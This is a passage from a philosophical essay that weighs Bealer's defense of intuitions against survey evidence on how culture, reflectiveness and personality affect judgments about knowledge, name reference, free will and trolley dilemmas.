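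Finally, people's answers may not express intuitions about the case. People may misread it, fill in details that the researchers left out, or avoid a true answer because it would sound misleading. Ludwig describes a healthy young man who hears the phone ring and walks across the room to answer it. He thinks many people asked whether the man tried to walk across the room would choose neither "yes" nor "no", since we usually say that someone tried only when there was some difficulty or a risk of failure. Yet an observer who wrongly believed that the man would probably fail could correctly say that he was at least trying. The observer's mistake doesn't change what the man did, so he did try, even though it would be odd to say so.

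These explanations do not all fit the same data. Different concepts can explain a difference between cultures, but not a shift between two groups that researchers have formed at random from the same population. The explanations also lead to different predictions. If haste is to blame, the variation should shrink when people take more time. If people misread the case, it should shrink when researchers check how they understood it. If two cultures have different concepts, the difference should remain after both measures. Experimenters can therefore test many of these explanations one at a time, even if they cannot test the guarantee. But they cannot exhaust Bealer's list, because it ends with interference of a kind nobody can yet foresee.

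### Bealer's claim that no experiment could refute the guarantee

In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, Bealer calls it misconceived to test the link between intuition and truth with a psychology experiment. He argues that the link has to hold only at a suitably high level of cognitive conditions, so people who fail at a lower level are no counterexample. Even if our whole intellectual culture went on failing forever, this would show only that our conditions were not good enough, and would leave open whether other possible beings could have better ones.

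Bealer does not claim that people must be basically rational. He contrasts his view with that of the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who thinks it impossible to test empirically for significant patterns of irrationality in human beings. Bealer accepts that individuals and groups can be tested for such patterns. He also accepts that a civilization might persistently get things wrong and be unable to discover this, though a superior species might. He compares his project with the 1930s work on what it means for a function to be computable, in which logicians analyzed a concept rather than observing people calculate.

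If the guarantee is a claim about what is necessary, Bealer is right that no survey can refute it. But by his own account, no experiment can confirm it either, so he cannot cite the wide agreement about Gettier cases as evidence for it. A more serious problem is that his own defense of the guarantee rests on intuitions about unusual cases, such as the multigon example. If researchers found that people's verdicts on these cases changed with the order in which the cases were presented, the guarantee might still be true, but we would have less reason to believe it.

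Bealer's charge that people who reject intuitions undermine their own position does not remove this worry. A critic can accept intuitions in general and still distrust those about certain kinds of cases, much as we generally trust our eyes but not in poor light.

### Competent and considered judgment

Ludwig defends intuitions by defining them more strictly than Bealer does. For him, an intuition is a judgment that a person forms solely from her competence with the concepts involved. The naive comprehension axiom is a problem for Bealer because he counts its seeming true as a genuine but false intuition. Ludwig can avoid this problem by denying that the seeming comes from competence alone. He compares intuition with memory. To say that someone remembers something is partly to say that her present thought comes from what she already knew.

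It follows that survey answers are not automatically intuitions. People with the same competence, who understood the case and the question in the same way and thought about them adequately, would give the same answer. When respondents' answers differ and no ambiguity explains it, some of the answers must come from something other than competence. Nor can we assume that the majority's answers come from competence. Many people wrongly believe that a fair coin is more likely to come up tails after a run of heads. Ludwig compares averaging survey answers with measuring gravity by sliding disks down planes at Hong Kong University and at Rutgers, without knowing how steep, long or rough the planes are. The averages might well differ between the two universities, but we would learn nothing about gravity from the difference.

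On this definition, intuitions are reliable because a judgment that comes from another source does not count as one. But a philosopher still has to work out which of her own judgments are intuitions, and Ludwig concedes that a judgment can seem to be one when it is not, just as we can seem to remember something that never happened. He argues that massive error is impossible, since people who made such errors would not possess the concepts. That still allows many errors about difficult cases, and the definition does not help anyone find them.

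Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, distinguishes surface intuitions, which surveys collect, from robust ones. He argues that when philosophers say what "we would say" about a case, they mean what competent users of the concept would say if they considered it in sufficiently ideal conditions and were influenced only by the meaning of the words. His main example is a survey by Shaun Nichols about John, a psychopath who has killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85% of the students surveyed said that John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong. Nichols took this as evidence against internalism about moral judgment, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motivation to avoid it.

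Kauppinen replies that nobody knows whether these students' intuitions were robust. He would ask them to imagine someone trying to persuade a friend that it is wrong to eat meat, and whether the friend has really been convinced if he feels no inclination to stop eating it. Students who say that he has not would then have to explain how this fits with what they said about John. Perhaps they meant that John "understands" only in the sense that he knows what other people call wrong. A robust intuition is one that would survive any amount of such questioning, so it closely resembles an intuition with Bealer's a priori stability.

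Kauppinen also doubts that a detached observer could establish who is competent. His example, from Kripke, is a group of people who tend to forget to carry when they add large numbers. They still mean addition by "plus", and will admit the slip if you point it out. A researcher who worked out their rule from their answers would wrongly conclude that they were correctly following some other rule. Going by the majority wouldn't help, since most people in a community could make the same slip.

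This is a good objection to inferring the content of a concept from a count of people's answers. But experiments can still bear on robust intuitions, because an experiment can include a conversation. Researchers could let people discuss a pair of cases for an hour, choose at random which case comes first, and see whether the order still affects the verdicts at the end. If it did, the discussion would not have produced robust intuitions. Kauppinen would answer that whoever leads the discussion has already taken a stand on what the concept is. He admits, however, that philosophers who use his method constantly risk suggesting answers to the people they question, and random assignment is one way to find out whether they do.

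He thinks philosophers may still rely on their own reflection, because they have spent years using ordinary concepts and correcting one another's mistakes. He compares knowing when a word applies to knowing how far to stand from someone in conversation. The comparison is apt, but people in different countries stand at different distances. Also, nobody learns the word "know" by being corrected about thought experiments such as the one in which a falling rock rewires a man's brain.

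### What the guarantee offers actual people

If the guarantee applies only in conditions that people may never reach, it seems to give them little reason to trust their intuitions now. Bealer answers in *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* that we approach those conditions collectively and on elementary questions, and can rely on our intuitions to that extent.

Bealer adds that intuitions about concrete cases have a better record than intuitions about general principles. Philosophers from Parmenides to A. J. Ayer built systems on principles they found compelling and their opponents found just as compellingly false. Concrete cases have settled some of these disputes. For example, behaviorists held that pain is a disposition to behave in certain ways, and most philosophers gave this up when they considered imaginary Spartans who feel pain but never show it. Bealer compares judging such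 cases to reading a needle's position on a dial, which scientists can usually agree on even when their theories conflict.

Being close to ideal conditions does not guarantee being close to the truth. A calculation with a single slip near the start can end far from the right answer. Bealer therefore also needs to claim that intuitions become more reliable as conditions improve, at least on elementary questions. His reason is that simpler questions leave fewer sources of error, but he concedes that "elementary" is vague. "If it is raining, then it is not the case that it is not raining" is clearly elementary. It is much less clear that the Truetemp and Gödel cases are elementary, though both are concrete. If we call a question elementary only when people agree about it, the claim that people agree about elementary questions is true by definition.

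The appeal to collective effort raises a related problem, because discussion removes some mistakes but can also entrench those that all the participants share. Bealer speaks of agreement among human subjects, not just among philosophers or people in one part of the world. If careful people in different cultures meant the same thing by the key words and still disagreed about simple cases after long discussion, the guarantee would be unaffected, but Bealer would lose much of his reason for thinking that human beings come close enough to benefit from it.

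## Judgments about knowledge, reference and free will in different groups

Most of the evidence about culture comes from surveys in which people read a short case and choose an answer without long discussion. The debate began with two of these surveys, one on knowledge by Weinberg and colleagues (2001) and one on how names refer, using the Gödel case, by Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich (2004). Both teams reported that people of Western and East Asian background tended to answer differently. When later researchers gave similar cases to many more people, the difference over Gettier cases largely disappeared, while the difference over names was real but smaller than it had first appeared.

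### The 2001 survey on knowledge

The psychologist Richard Nisbett had reported that East Asians tend to classify things by how similar they are, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. A Gettier case closely resembles an ordinary case of knowledge and differs mainly in how the belief comes to be true. Weinberg and colleagues therefore suspected that East Asians would be more willing to call it knowledge. In their case, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob believes that she drives an American car. Thieves have recently stolen the Buick, but Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Participants had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill's car is American or only believes it.

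They also used the Truetemp case and two others. In the tobacco case, Jim has good evidence that nicotine without smoking does not cause cancer. The tobacco companies could have faked this evidence, but they did not. In the zebra case, a visitor to a zoo sees a zebra and believes it is one, though he could not have distinguished it from a cleverly painted mule.

Most participants were students at Rutgers University in New Jersey. The researchers grouped them by ethnic background, so people in different groups often attended the same lectures. To compare social classes, the researchers stopped adults in nearby streets and separated those who had been to college from those who had not. The table gives the share of each group that answered "really knows", for the comparisons the researchers reported as significant.

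| Case | Groups compared | "Really knows" | Printed probability | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truetemp | Western / East Asian | 32% of 189 / 12% of 25 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| Buick | Western / East Asian | 26% of 66 / 57% of 23 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Buick | Western / South Asian | 26% of 66 / 61% of 23 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Tobacco | Western / South Asian | 11% of 66 / 30% of 23 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
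| Zebra | Western / South Asian | 31% of 62 / 50% of 24 | 0.050 | 0.13 |
| Zebra | College / no college | 12% of 34 / 33% of 24 | 0.038 | 0.06 |
| Tobacco | College / no college | 17% of 35 / 50% of 24 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

The printed probabilities are too low, because they give only the chance of getting exactly the observed counts. The last column corrects this by adding the chances of all results at least as improbable, in either direction. Both zebra results then miss the usual 5% threshold, but the Buick results remain significant.

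The Buick case is also the only one in which the majority verdict differed between ethnic groups. About three-quarters of the Western students said that Bob only believes, while most of the East Asian and South Asian students said that he knows. In the Truetemp case, most people in both groups denied knowledge, and only the size of the majority differed.

Weinberg and colleagues then changed the Truetemp story to give the community a larger role. In one version, scientists sent by the elders rewire the man's brain. In another, a meteor changes the brains of everybody on his island. The researchers expected East Asians to care more about what a community approves or shares, and the difference between East Asians and Westerners was indeed no longer significant. But only 20 East Asians read the elders version and only ten Westerners read the meteor version, and comparisons with groups this small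 often miss a real difference.

Perhaps some students used "know" to mean "feel sure", as gamblers do when they say they just knew a horse would win. To check this, the researchers described a man who gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads and happens to be right. Only two of 61 Western students and none of eight East Asian students said he knew. This makes that explanation of the Buick result less likely, though a sample of eight can't show much about East Asian students in general.

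### Repeating the knowledge cases

When Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the Buick case in 2015, they found no evidence of a cultural difference. Knobe lists several other studies that found none on Gettier cases, and reports failed attempts to reproduce the differences on the Truetemp, tobacco and zebra cases. The zebra case may still be open, because Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, cite a study of 415 people, then under review, that found a difference between Western and Indian participants.

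Stich co-wrote the 2001 survey, but he and Machery have helped to gather some of the best evidence against its main result. They and several colleagues first put two Gettier cases to people in the United States, Japan, Brazil and India. At least when asked in certain ways, people in all four countries tended to deny that the protagonist had knowledge. Because four large industrial countries are a narrow sample, and some of the participants were students, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2017) extended the work to 24 sites and 17 languages in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*.

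In the case the researchers used, Paul Jones's wife Mary has not come home, so he phones a hospital. The person who answers says that a Mary Jones has been admitted after a car crash, and Paul rushes out. The patient is another woman of the same name, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital, so his belief that she is in a hospital is true. The researchers removed participants who failed a comprehension question or thought Paul's belief was unjustified, which left 2,230 of the original 2,838.

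They asked about Paul's knowledge twice. The plain question was whether he knew that his wife was in a hospital, yes or no. The answers differed significantly from an even split at 11 of the 24 sites. Of these, most people said "no" in Portugal, Britain, the United States, Brazil, China and South Korea, and "yes" in France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran and among Bedouins in Israel. The researchers found no geographical or linguistic pattern.

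In the contrastive question, people chose between saying that Paul knew and saying that he thought he knew but did not actually know. With this wording, between 70% and 90% of people at 23 of the sites denied that he knew. These sites included one in a non-industrial society, the Nasa people of Colombia, where about three-quarters denied it. The exception was the Bedouin group, which had only 21 members, and the researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from its answers until someone repeats the study.

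Machery and colleagues prefer the contrastive question because it rules out the loose sense of "know". A critic could reply that the phrase "thought he knew" encourages people to choose that option by drawing attention to Paul's mistake. Everyone also answered the plain question first, so the contrastive one may have made some of them reconsider. Both effects could raise the share who deny knowledge in every country, and the agreement between countries would then depend partly on how the question was asked.

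Still, the result counts against the original claim that Westerners and East Asians have opposite intuitions about Gettier cases. Most people in China and South Korea denied knowledge on both questions, but most people in France and Italy did not. The result also fits Bealer's belief that people broadly agree about simple concrete cases. But 70% to 90% agreement leaves a sizeable minority who gave the other answer, even after the researchers had removed people who misunderstood the facts.

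### Who "Gödel" refers to

In the 2004 survey, 72 people in the United States and Hong Kong read two cases like Kripke's Gödel case and two Jonah cases, in which the story people associate with a name gradually changes until it fits nobody. On a descriptivist theory, the name then refers to no one, while on the causal-historical theory it still refers to the original person.

The groups differed only on the Gödel cases. Most Hong Kong participants chose the descriptivist answer, that John was talking about Schmidt, the man who really proved the theorem. The American participants were more inclined to say that John was talking about Gödel, but they disagreed a good deal among themselves.

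van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues (2020), in *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names*, combined this survey with later ones in a meta-analysis of 13 studies and 4,691 people. Most of the Western samples were American and most of the East Asian samples came from Hong Kong, but there were also samples from several European countries, Japan, Mongolia and mainland China. The table gives their estimates of the share who chose the causal-historical answer, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

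| Cases | Western | East Asian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 58% (52–62) | 50% (41–59) | 8 points |
| Gödel cases in the original design | 55% (50–59) | 36% (32–41) | 19 points |
| Gödel cases with a clearer question | 66% (60–72) | 39% (28–52) | 27 points |

The clearer question asks whom the reader would take John to be talking about. It is meant to stop people from answering about the person John himself has in mind. Only six sets of answers are to this question, so the last row is the least certain.

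van Dongen and colleagues also compared the groups directly, using only studies that had tested both. On the original Gödel cases, Westerners were 1.36 times as likely as East Asians to give the causal-historical answer, and the confidence interval (1.20 to 1.54) excludes 1, which would mean no difference. Across all cases the ratio was 1.18. The results varied so much between studies, however, that they expected the next study of this broader kind to produce a ratio anywhere from 0.96 to 1.44. A single survey could therefore easily miss the difference, as one attempt to replicate the original with 181 people did.

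Results without the Gödel cases showed no cultural difference, so the evidence doesn't establish that East Asians are descriptivists about names in general. As Knobe points out, the Gödel story is also about a man who takes credit for someone else's work, and people in different cultures may be reacting differently to that.

Knobe pooled the individual answers to all the cases in the meta-analysis's data and found that 56% of Western and 45% of Asian answers were causal-historical. He gives the Western share of descriptivist answers as 48%, but the correct figure is presumably 44%, since 48% would bring the Western total to 104%. His percentages differ slightly from the 58% and 50% in the meta-analysis because he counted every answer equally, while a meta-analysis estimates an average across studies. Both methods produce a modest gap. But Knobe also describes Asian participants as close to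 evenly split on the Gödel cases, which makes the difference seem smaller than it is in the studies closest to the original. In those studies, Asian participants preferred the descriptivist answer by 64% to 36%.

Even in those studies, there is more disagreement within each group than between them. If the causal-historical answer is right for everyone, 45% of Westerners and 64% of East Asians are wrong, an average of 54.5% when the two groups are weighted equally. If East Asians had answered exactly as Westerners did, the average would still have been 45%. If the descriptivist answer is right instead, the average error is 45.5%, and it would have been 36% if Westerners had answered as East Asians did. Either way, the cultural gap adds only 9.5 percentage points to the average error.

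Nearly half of Western participants reject Kripke's answer, which is odd because the question seems to be about their own language. Knobe suggests that there may be no single right answer, since native speakers could hardly be so wrong about something so basic.

Another possibility is that people use names correctly but are bad at describing how they use them. In *The Reference of Proper Names*, Devitt and Porot (2018) argue that experiments on reference should test how people use names rather than ask for their intuitions about them. They had participants produce their own sentences, and they report that the results count decisively against classical description theories. If they are right, many people who choose the descriptivist answer still use the name as Kripke says they should. This would help a defender of ordinary competence with names more than it would help Bealer, because he ties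 full understanding to having the right intuitions, at least in good enough conditions. On his account, using a word correctly is not enough for full understanding.

### Free will in a deterministic universe

Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages. About half of them read about a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens. In that universe, a man called Bill kills his wife and three children with a bomb so that he can be with his secretary. The question is whether Bill acted freely. "Yes" is the compatibilist answer, that free will is possible even if earlier events determine everything we do, and "no" is the incompatibilist answer.

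This case is hard to understand, or at least hard to accept. Of the 2,381 people who read it, 31% failed a comprehension question by denying that earlier events had brought about the murder. The researchers excluded them from the main analysis. Of the remaining 1,645, 47% said that Bill acted freely and 53% said that he did not, so misreading of this kind cannot explain their disagreement.

The researchers found no significant difference between Asia, Europe, the Middle East and the Americas in how people split over Bill's freedom. If culture explained the disagreement, some regions should have had large compatibilist majorities and others large incompatibilist ones. Knobe had expected a cultural difference on this question before he took part in an earlier cross-cultural study, which also found none.

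The data vary more than the regional averages suggest. Hannikainen and colleagues found significant differences between individual sites, which can cancel out when countries are averaged into regions. The regions also differed over how much blame Bill deserved. On a scale from 1 to 7, Asian participants blamed him about 0.8 points more than Europeans, although they were no more likely to say that he acted freely.

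The researchers found a larger difference when they compared Bill with a second murderer. The other half of the participants read about Martin, who decides by himself to kill a friend. Unknown to him, scientists have put a chip in his brain and would have used it to make him kill the friend if he had decided not to, but they never have to interfere. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used cases like this to argue that a person can act freely even if he could not have done otherwise. More than 80% of participants agreed that Martin acted freely, but Asians were less likely to say so than people elsewhere.

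In most places outside Asia, people considered Martin freer than Bill, but the researchers found no such difference in mainland China, Hong Kong and Indonesia. They suggest that Westerners tend to explain behavior by a person's character, so it matters to them whether an act begins with the person. Many Asians, on this account, give more weight to the situation and see both men as under outside pressure. This explanation fits earlier work on attribution (how people assign causes to behavior), but the two stories differ in many other ways that could also explain the result, since one involves a bomb and a murdered family and the other involves mad scientists and an affair.

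So people in the different regions agreed about Bill's freedom but disagreed about whether he was less free than Martin. A survey that used only one of the cases could have found either stability or cultural difference, depending on the case.

### Reflectiveness and personality

Individual differences within cultures can be as large as the differences between them. Knobe divided the people who had read about Bill by their score on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and 42% of those with the lowest score gave the incompatibilist answer, compared with 63% of those with the highest. Hannikainen and colleagues found the same tendency in Asia as elsewhere.

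Among the least reflective people, 58% were on the compatibilist side, while 63% of the most reflective were on the incompatibilist side. Someone who defends intuitions by blaming poor cognitive conditions might welcome this change, since people who think more carefully should do better. But they should also agree with each other more, and the majority was only five percentage points larger.

Gettier cases are more encouraging for a defender. On the contrastive question about Paul and his wife, the odds of denying that he knew were 2.7 times as high for people with the top reflection score as for those with the lowest. If 75% of the lowest scorers denied it, that ratio would mean about 89% of the highest scorers did. Machery and colleagues conclude that people who say Paul knew may be making a slip that doesn't show their real competence with the concept. But they note that earlier studies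 had found no effect of reflection on such judgments. And the reflection test measures a general habit of resisting tempting answers, not how long anyone thought about Paul.

Answers also varied with personality. In the same study, more conscientious people were less likely to deny that Paul knew. In the researchers' illustration of the effect's size, if 80% of the least conscientious people denied it, about 60% of the most conscientious would. In the free-will study, extraverts were slightly more inclined to say that Bill acted freely. The correlation was 0.09, weaker than the correlation of −0.16 between reflectiveness and the same answer.

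Machery and colleagues see no reason to prefer conscientious people's judgments about knowledge to those of less conscientious people, or the reverse, and think that we ought to suspend judgment in such cases. Knobe is more hopeful because he regards links between such traits and intuitions as clues to the psychological processes behind an intuition, which may indicate which intuitions to trust. This could work for reflectiveness, but someone would first have to explain why conscientiousness affects the judgment at all.

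### Whether differences exist, and how large they are

In a 2019 paper, Knobe concluded that demographic factors have shockingly little effect on philosophical intuitions, citing 30 studies by 91 researchers, with 12,696 participants in total. Stich and Machery replied that he had cherry-picked these studies. They listed 100 studies by 205 researchers that report demographic differences, and noted that Knobe's references included only four of the papers reporting them. An earlier version of their reply, quoted in Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, counted 90 studies and more than 75,000 participants. The published list covers more than 40 million participants, but all except about 93,000 of them come from three studies.

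The two sides disagree less about whether differences exist than this exchange suggests. Knobe allowed for some in 2019, and in his 2021 paper he accepts several, including the cultural differences over the Gödel and Frankfurt cases. He also accepts that intuitions vary with personality and thinking style. Stich and Machery count these as demographic features, along with academic discipline and how easily a person feels disgust. Knobe uses "demographic" for groups such as cultures, genders and age groups. Many of the studies on Stich and Machery's list are therefore compatible with what he now says.

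Stich and Machery's list shows that demographic differences sometimes occur, but not how large they are. Stich and Machery leave out effect sizes, explaining that the original researchers did not always calculate them. Size matters because a big enough study can detect a trivial difference. One of the three enormous studies, on moral judgments in men and women, had 348,660 participants. With that many people split equally between two groups, a gap of half a percentage point on a yes-or-no question would be statistically significant.

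A list of studies that found differences also cannot show how common differences are, because it leaves out the comparisons that found none. Knobe's list of studies that found similarities has the opposite problem. A better test is to choose the cases first and then report every result. Toni Adleberg and two colleagues did roughly this in 2015, when they tested 14 cases for which other researchers had suggested a gender difference. They found a difference in only one case, about whether a person could know that she is not a brain in a vat.

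Both sides cite some of the same studies. Knobe uses the survey about Bill and Martin to show that disagreement over free will is stable across cultures, while Stich and Machery list it as reporting a cultural difference. Both are right, about different parts of the results. Stich and Machery's list even includes a paper by Kim and Yuan, who state in its title that there are no cross-cultural differences in the Buick case. A note in the list refers the reader to one of that paper's footnotes.

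The two sides also draw different lessons from failed replications. Stich and Machery accept that several early findings did not replicate, and left them off their list. But they point out that all the failures Knobe cited in 2019 concerned just two papers, the 2001 survey and a 2013 paper on gender. Both papers openly challenged the way philosophers work, and so attracted people who wanted to check them. As far as Stich and Machery knew, nobody had tried to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies that Knobe cited as evidence of similarity. This is a fair warning against treating those studies as settled, but it is no reason to accept the 2001 result again, since the large surveys on Gettier cases asked people in many countries directly.

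Culture makes some difference to judgments about the cases in this section, but usually not enough for majorities in different groups to give opposite answers. Critics argue that we would have had different intuitions if we had grown up elsewhere. That argument is much weaker for Gettier cases than it seemed in 2001, but it still has some force for the Gödel case. The evidence on moral cases is separate and covers more countries.

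The intuitions could be perfectly stable across cultures and still be unreliable, as the even split over Bill shows. If about half the people in every region say that Bill acted freely and half say that he did not, the defender can't explain the disagreement by saying that different cultures have different concepts of freedom. She would have to say that people in the same town have different concepts, or that about half of people everywhere misunderstand the concept or are thinking badly about the case.

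## Moral judgments in different cultures

Psychologists have tested trolley cases in more countries than any of the cases about knowledge, names or free will. In nearly every sample, more people approve of killing one person to save five in Switch than in Push. However, the share who approve differs a good deal from place to place. People in some small communities also seem to give little weight to distinctions that matter to most Westerners, such as the one between an accident and a deliberate wrong.

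### Shared rankings and different levels of approval

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. They used Switch, a version of Push, and a third case called Loop, in which the side track curves back toward the five, who survive only because the one person's body stops the trolley. On average across countries, 81% of people said the bystander should act in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Push. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

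This is a ranking of percentages, so it doesn't show that each person ranks the cases this way. When approval falls from 81% to 51%, as many as 70% of people may have given the same answer to both cases. Countries with the same ranking can also reach different verdicts on a case. Average approval in Push is close to half and varies widely between countries, so the majority almost certainly favored pushing in some countries and opposed it in others.

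The visitors chose to take part, and about 20,000 of them also answered questions about themselves. Three-quarters of these were men, three-quarters were under 32, and 73% had been to college. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for whole nations. Young, educated internet users in different countries may also resemble one another more than they resemble their neighbors, which would make the agreement look wider than it is.

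Henrik Ahlenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö surveyed random samples of 1,000 people each in the United States, Russia and China, and published the results in 2012. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, quote the American and Chinese figures. The table compares them with the averages from the website and the results from a village in Nicaragua, where Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, asked about 30 people each question. Besides the trolley cases, Winking and Koster used a cattle stampede that a man could stop by closing a gate or by pushing someone into its path.

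| People asked | Favored acting in Switch | Favored acting in Push |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 42 countries | 81% | 51% |
| United States | 81% | 39% |
| China | 52% | 22% |
| Nicaraguan village, trolley | 94% | 78% |
| Nicaraguan village, stampede | 94% | 62% |

The order is the same in every row, but the share of Nicaraguan villagers who would push a man to his death is larger than the share of Chinese respondents who would flip a switch.

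*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) looked for the reasons behind the ranking. The researchers recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they grouped as Western, Eastern and Southern, and asked them to rate how acceptable the killing was from 1 to 9. In all three groups, people gave lower ratings when the killer had to use his own physical force on the victim. In the trolley version, the difference was about 0.6 points in the West, 0.9 in the East and 1.1 in the South.

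In the West, force also mattered more, by about 1.2 points, when the victim's death was a means of saving the others. The researchers found no sign of this in the East in their main analysis, but it included only 323 Eastern participants for this question instead of the planned 1,800. They had excluded 81% of the full sample, most often because people already knew such dilemmas. With everyone included, they found strong evidence of the same pattern in the East for the trolley version, though not for a similar speedboat story. The study therefore gives little reason to think that Eastern and Western participants draw different distinctions.

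A tendency that everyone shares may still be a mistake. For example, it is hard to see why using one's own muscles should by itself make a killing worse. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies generally condemned a wrong less severely if it had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had approved of it. This tendency is also hard to justify. Agreement of this kind therefore does little to support Bealer's claim that people come close to ideal conditions on simple cases.

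### What can differ besides the moral verdict

People who answer a moral question differently may disagree about morality itself, picturing the same act with the same consequences but differing on whether it is wrong. They may also assume different facts, such as whether the victim's relatives will take revenge. The act or the answer may have a different social meaning where they live. For example, saying "I would push him" may make the speaker seem dangerous in one community and sensible in another. They may also use the response scale differently, since some people avoid its ends.

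Only basic moral disagreement bears directly on whether people possess the concept of wrongness. If one person imagines that a killing will start a feud and another does not, they are judging different acts, and both can be right. Both can also be right if a gesture is a grave insult in one place and harmless in another. And if someone answers to protect her reputation, or picks the middle of the scale out of politeness, her answer doesn't express an intuition about the case.

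When none of this applies and people mean the same thing by "wrong", opposite moral judgments are evidence that someone's understanding is incomplete, though haste or inattention could also explain the disagreement.

### Chinese and Western answers to Switch

The gap of 29 percentage points between Americans and Chinese in Switch is as large as the largest cultural gap over the Gödel case. But it probably overstates the difference between East and West. Awad and colleagues found that the United States is among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice one person, while China and Japan are among the least willing in the East. Bago and colleagues found no evidence that people in more collectivist countries approve less of such sacrifices.

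Awad and colleagues suggest a different explanation, based on how easily people can leave old relationships and form new ones. Other studies have found that people trust someone less if he is willing to sacrifice one person to save five. Losing a friend's trust is worse where new friends are hard to find, so people there have more reason not to endorse the sacrifice. Across 23 countries, ease of forming new relationships correlated with approval of the sacrifice at 0.67 for Switch and 0.64 for Push. The correlations were higher still among Asian countries, but their reported significance levels imply that only six countries were included. The studies of trust also came from Western countries, so nobody had shown that endorsing the sacrifice reduces trust in places where new friends are hard to find.

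If this explanation is correct, people may agree about what is morally right but differ in what they are willing to say. Awad and colleagues add that social pressure could also change what people believe, by making some options unthinkable. In that case, people's moral judgments would differ too, and social pressure would explain why.

Jiang and Harvey tried to separate people's own choices from their beliefs about what others accept. They asked 94 English and 94 Chinese participants how likely they were to act, and how many people in 100 would find acting morally acceptable. The two groups gave similar estimates of other people's opinions, but the Chinese participants said they were less likely to act. Jiang and Harvey suggest that the Chinese participants cared more about those who would disapprove. However, they did not ask whether participants themselves found acting acceptable, which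 can differ from whether they would act. In an earlier experiment that they cite, people chose to act 51% of the time but judged acting acceptable 43% of the time.

The best candidate for a basic moral difference comes from another study that Jiang and Harvey cite. In it, the most common reason Chinese participants gave for not flipping the switch in the trolley problem was that they had no right to intervene. This is more naturally taken at face value, as a moral view about whether a bystander may decide who dies, though Jiang and Harvey connect it with a fear of blame. But Western participants may also think that some people have no right to intervene, and may just apply this to fewer bystanders.

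### Villages in Mexico, Nicaragua and Papua

In 2010, Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser published five experiments in a rural Mayan community in Mexico. In one kind of case, a truck speeds toward five pedestrians. A bystander can save them either by calling to a man across the road, who will then walk into the truck's path, or by keeping quiet while a man already walking that way steps in front of it. People in industrialized countries usually judge an action that causes death to be worse than a failure to prevent it. Winking and Koster report that the Mayan participants did not, though they did distinguish cases by whether the killer touched the victim or used him as a means.

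Each of the five experiments had only 30 or 31 participants, according to Stich and Machery's list, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. But Winking and Koster used the same procedure with 120 adults in Nicaragua and found no difference either. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), the average rating was 3.51 for keeping quiet and 3.58 for calling the man over.

Abarbanell and Hauser suggested that people in a close-knit village imagine the characters as acquaintances. Participants in earlier research cared about the difference between acting and failing to act when the story concerned strangers, but not when it concerned friends. If so, the villagers and the Westerners might both accept that you owe a friend a warning and differ only in who they take the characters to be. This can't fully explain the results, because the Mayan participants rated action and omission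 about equally bad, while the Nicaraguans rated them about equally good.

The Nicaraguans' comments suggest that many of them were making a real moral judgment. In 73% of their unprompted comments, they appealed to the number of lives saved. Some participants also considered consequences that the story leaves out, such as the work of burying five people or the number of children who would lose their fathers. These consequences strengthen the case for sacrifice in a small village, so part of the unusually high approval may depend on the facts participants assumed.

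The answers also depended on the kind of question. When Winking and Koster asked people what they would do, 94% said they would close the gate on the stampede, but only 62% said they would push the man. When people rated another man's decision, the averages were 3.68 for closing the gate and 3.44 for pushing, and the difference was not significant. The averages for the trolley versions were 3.70 and 3.64. The ranking found in 42 countries therefore nearly disappeared when villagers judged someone else's act.

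*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that the Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, were less in favor of sacrificing one person to save more than Canadians were. Winking and Koster describe the Yali's rate of approval as the lowest on record. The researchers who worked there attributed this largely to fear that the victim's relatives would avenge him. A Yali participant who refuses to kill one man may therefore be trying to prevent more deaths, just as a Canadian who flips the switch is. Researchers could test this by adding to the story that nobody will seek revenge.

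### Deliberate and accidental wrongs

Most Westerners blame a man less for taking someone's bag by mistake than for stealing it. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told stories of this kind to 322 people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones, Los Angeles and a rural community. In some stories the man acted deliberately or had a motive for the act, and in others he acted by accident or had a reason to avoid it. Overall, the odds of a judgment one point harsher were about five times as high when the act was deliberate or motivated. The effect was largest in the two Western groups, and it was not significant overall among the Himba or the Yasawa Islanders of Fiji.

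The difference also depended on the offense. Intention multiplied the odds by 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning a well and only 1.5 for eating forbidden food. Societies differed most about theft. Each society had about 32 people. For each offense, roughly 16 of them heard a deliberate or motivated version and 16 heard one of the others, so the results for a single society and offense are quite uncertain.

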